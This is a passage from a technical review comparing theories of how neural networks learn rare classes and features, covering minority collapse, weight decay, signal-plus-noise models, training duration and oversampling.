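| Fang and colleagues; Hong and Ling | An adjustable vector for each example | Classes have different weight vectors | Relative class sizes, and in Hong and Ling's version also their absolute sizes | Absent | Rare classes merge at a finite imbalance |

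Some of these results differ because the researchers asked different questions. Liao and colleagues assume plentiful data and find that relative frequency still matters. Montanari and Wang assume every example contains the feature and ask how many examples are enough to learn it. Both results are compatible with a network needing a minimum number of examples that contain a rare feature. A feature could appear in enough examples to stand out from the noise, yet few neurons could specialise in it because other features are more common.

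The theories conflict on training accuracy. In the signal-plus-noise model, the network fits the rare training examples perfectly and fails only on new ones. After minority collapse, it also cannot fit all the rare training examples, because it gives several classes the same probability. The conflict comes from weight decay, which the standard signal-plus-noise theorems leave out. A developer could therefore check training accuracy on rare classes, then reduce weight decay and see whether the classes separate.

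They also differ on whether longer training helps. In Kou and colleagues' ReLU network, the balance between the feature and memorised noise hardly changes after the early steps. In a run by Montanari and Wang with n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed high and the weights were still nearly unrelated to the hidden direction. Much later, the neuron learned the direction and the gap between training and test loss closed. The results probably differ because Montanari and Wang's single neuron has far fewer weights than examples, so it cannot fit every example by memorising noise. Its training loss levelled off at about 0.6, so the examples continued to influence the weights. Kou and colleagues assume many more dimensions than examples, which lets their network fit every example and leaves little gradient for later learning.

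Adding more common examples is harmless under the count rule but hurts under the count-and-share rule and in the layer-peeled model. The harm comes from added noise in the first of these two theories and from limits on weight length in the second, so seeing it in an experiment does not show which of these two theories is right.

Hong and Ling suggest oversampling the rare classes just enough to prevent them from merging. This could separate the classes on the training set. However, copying examples does not improve the ratio of feature to noise, so the network might still rely on memorised backgrounds and fail on new photographs.
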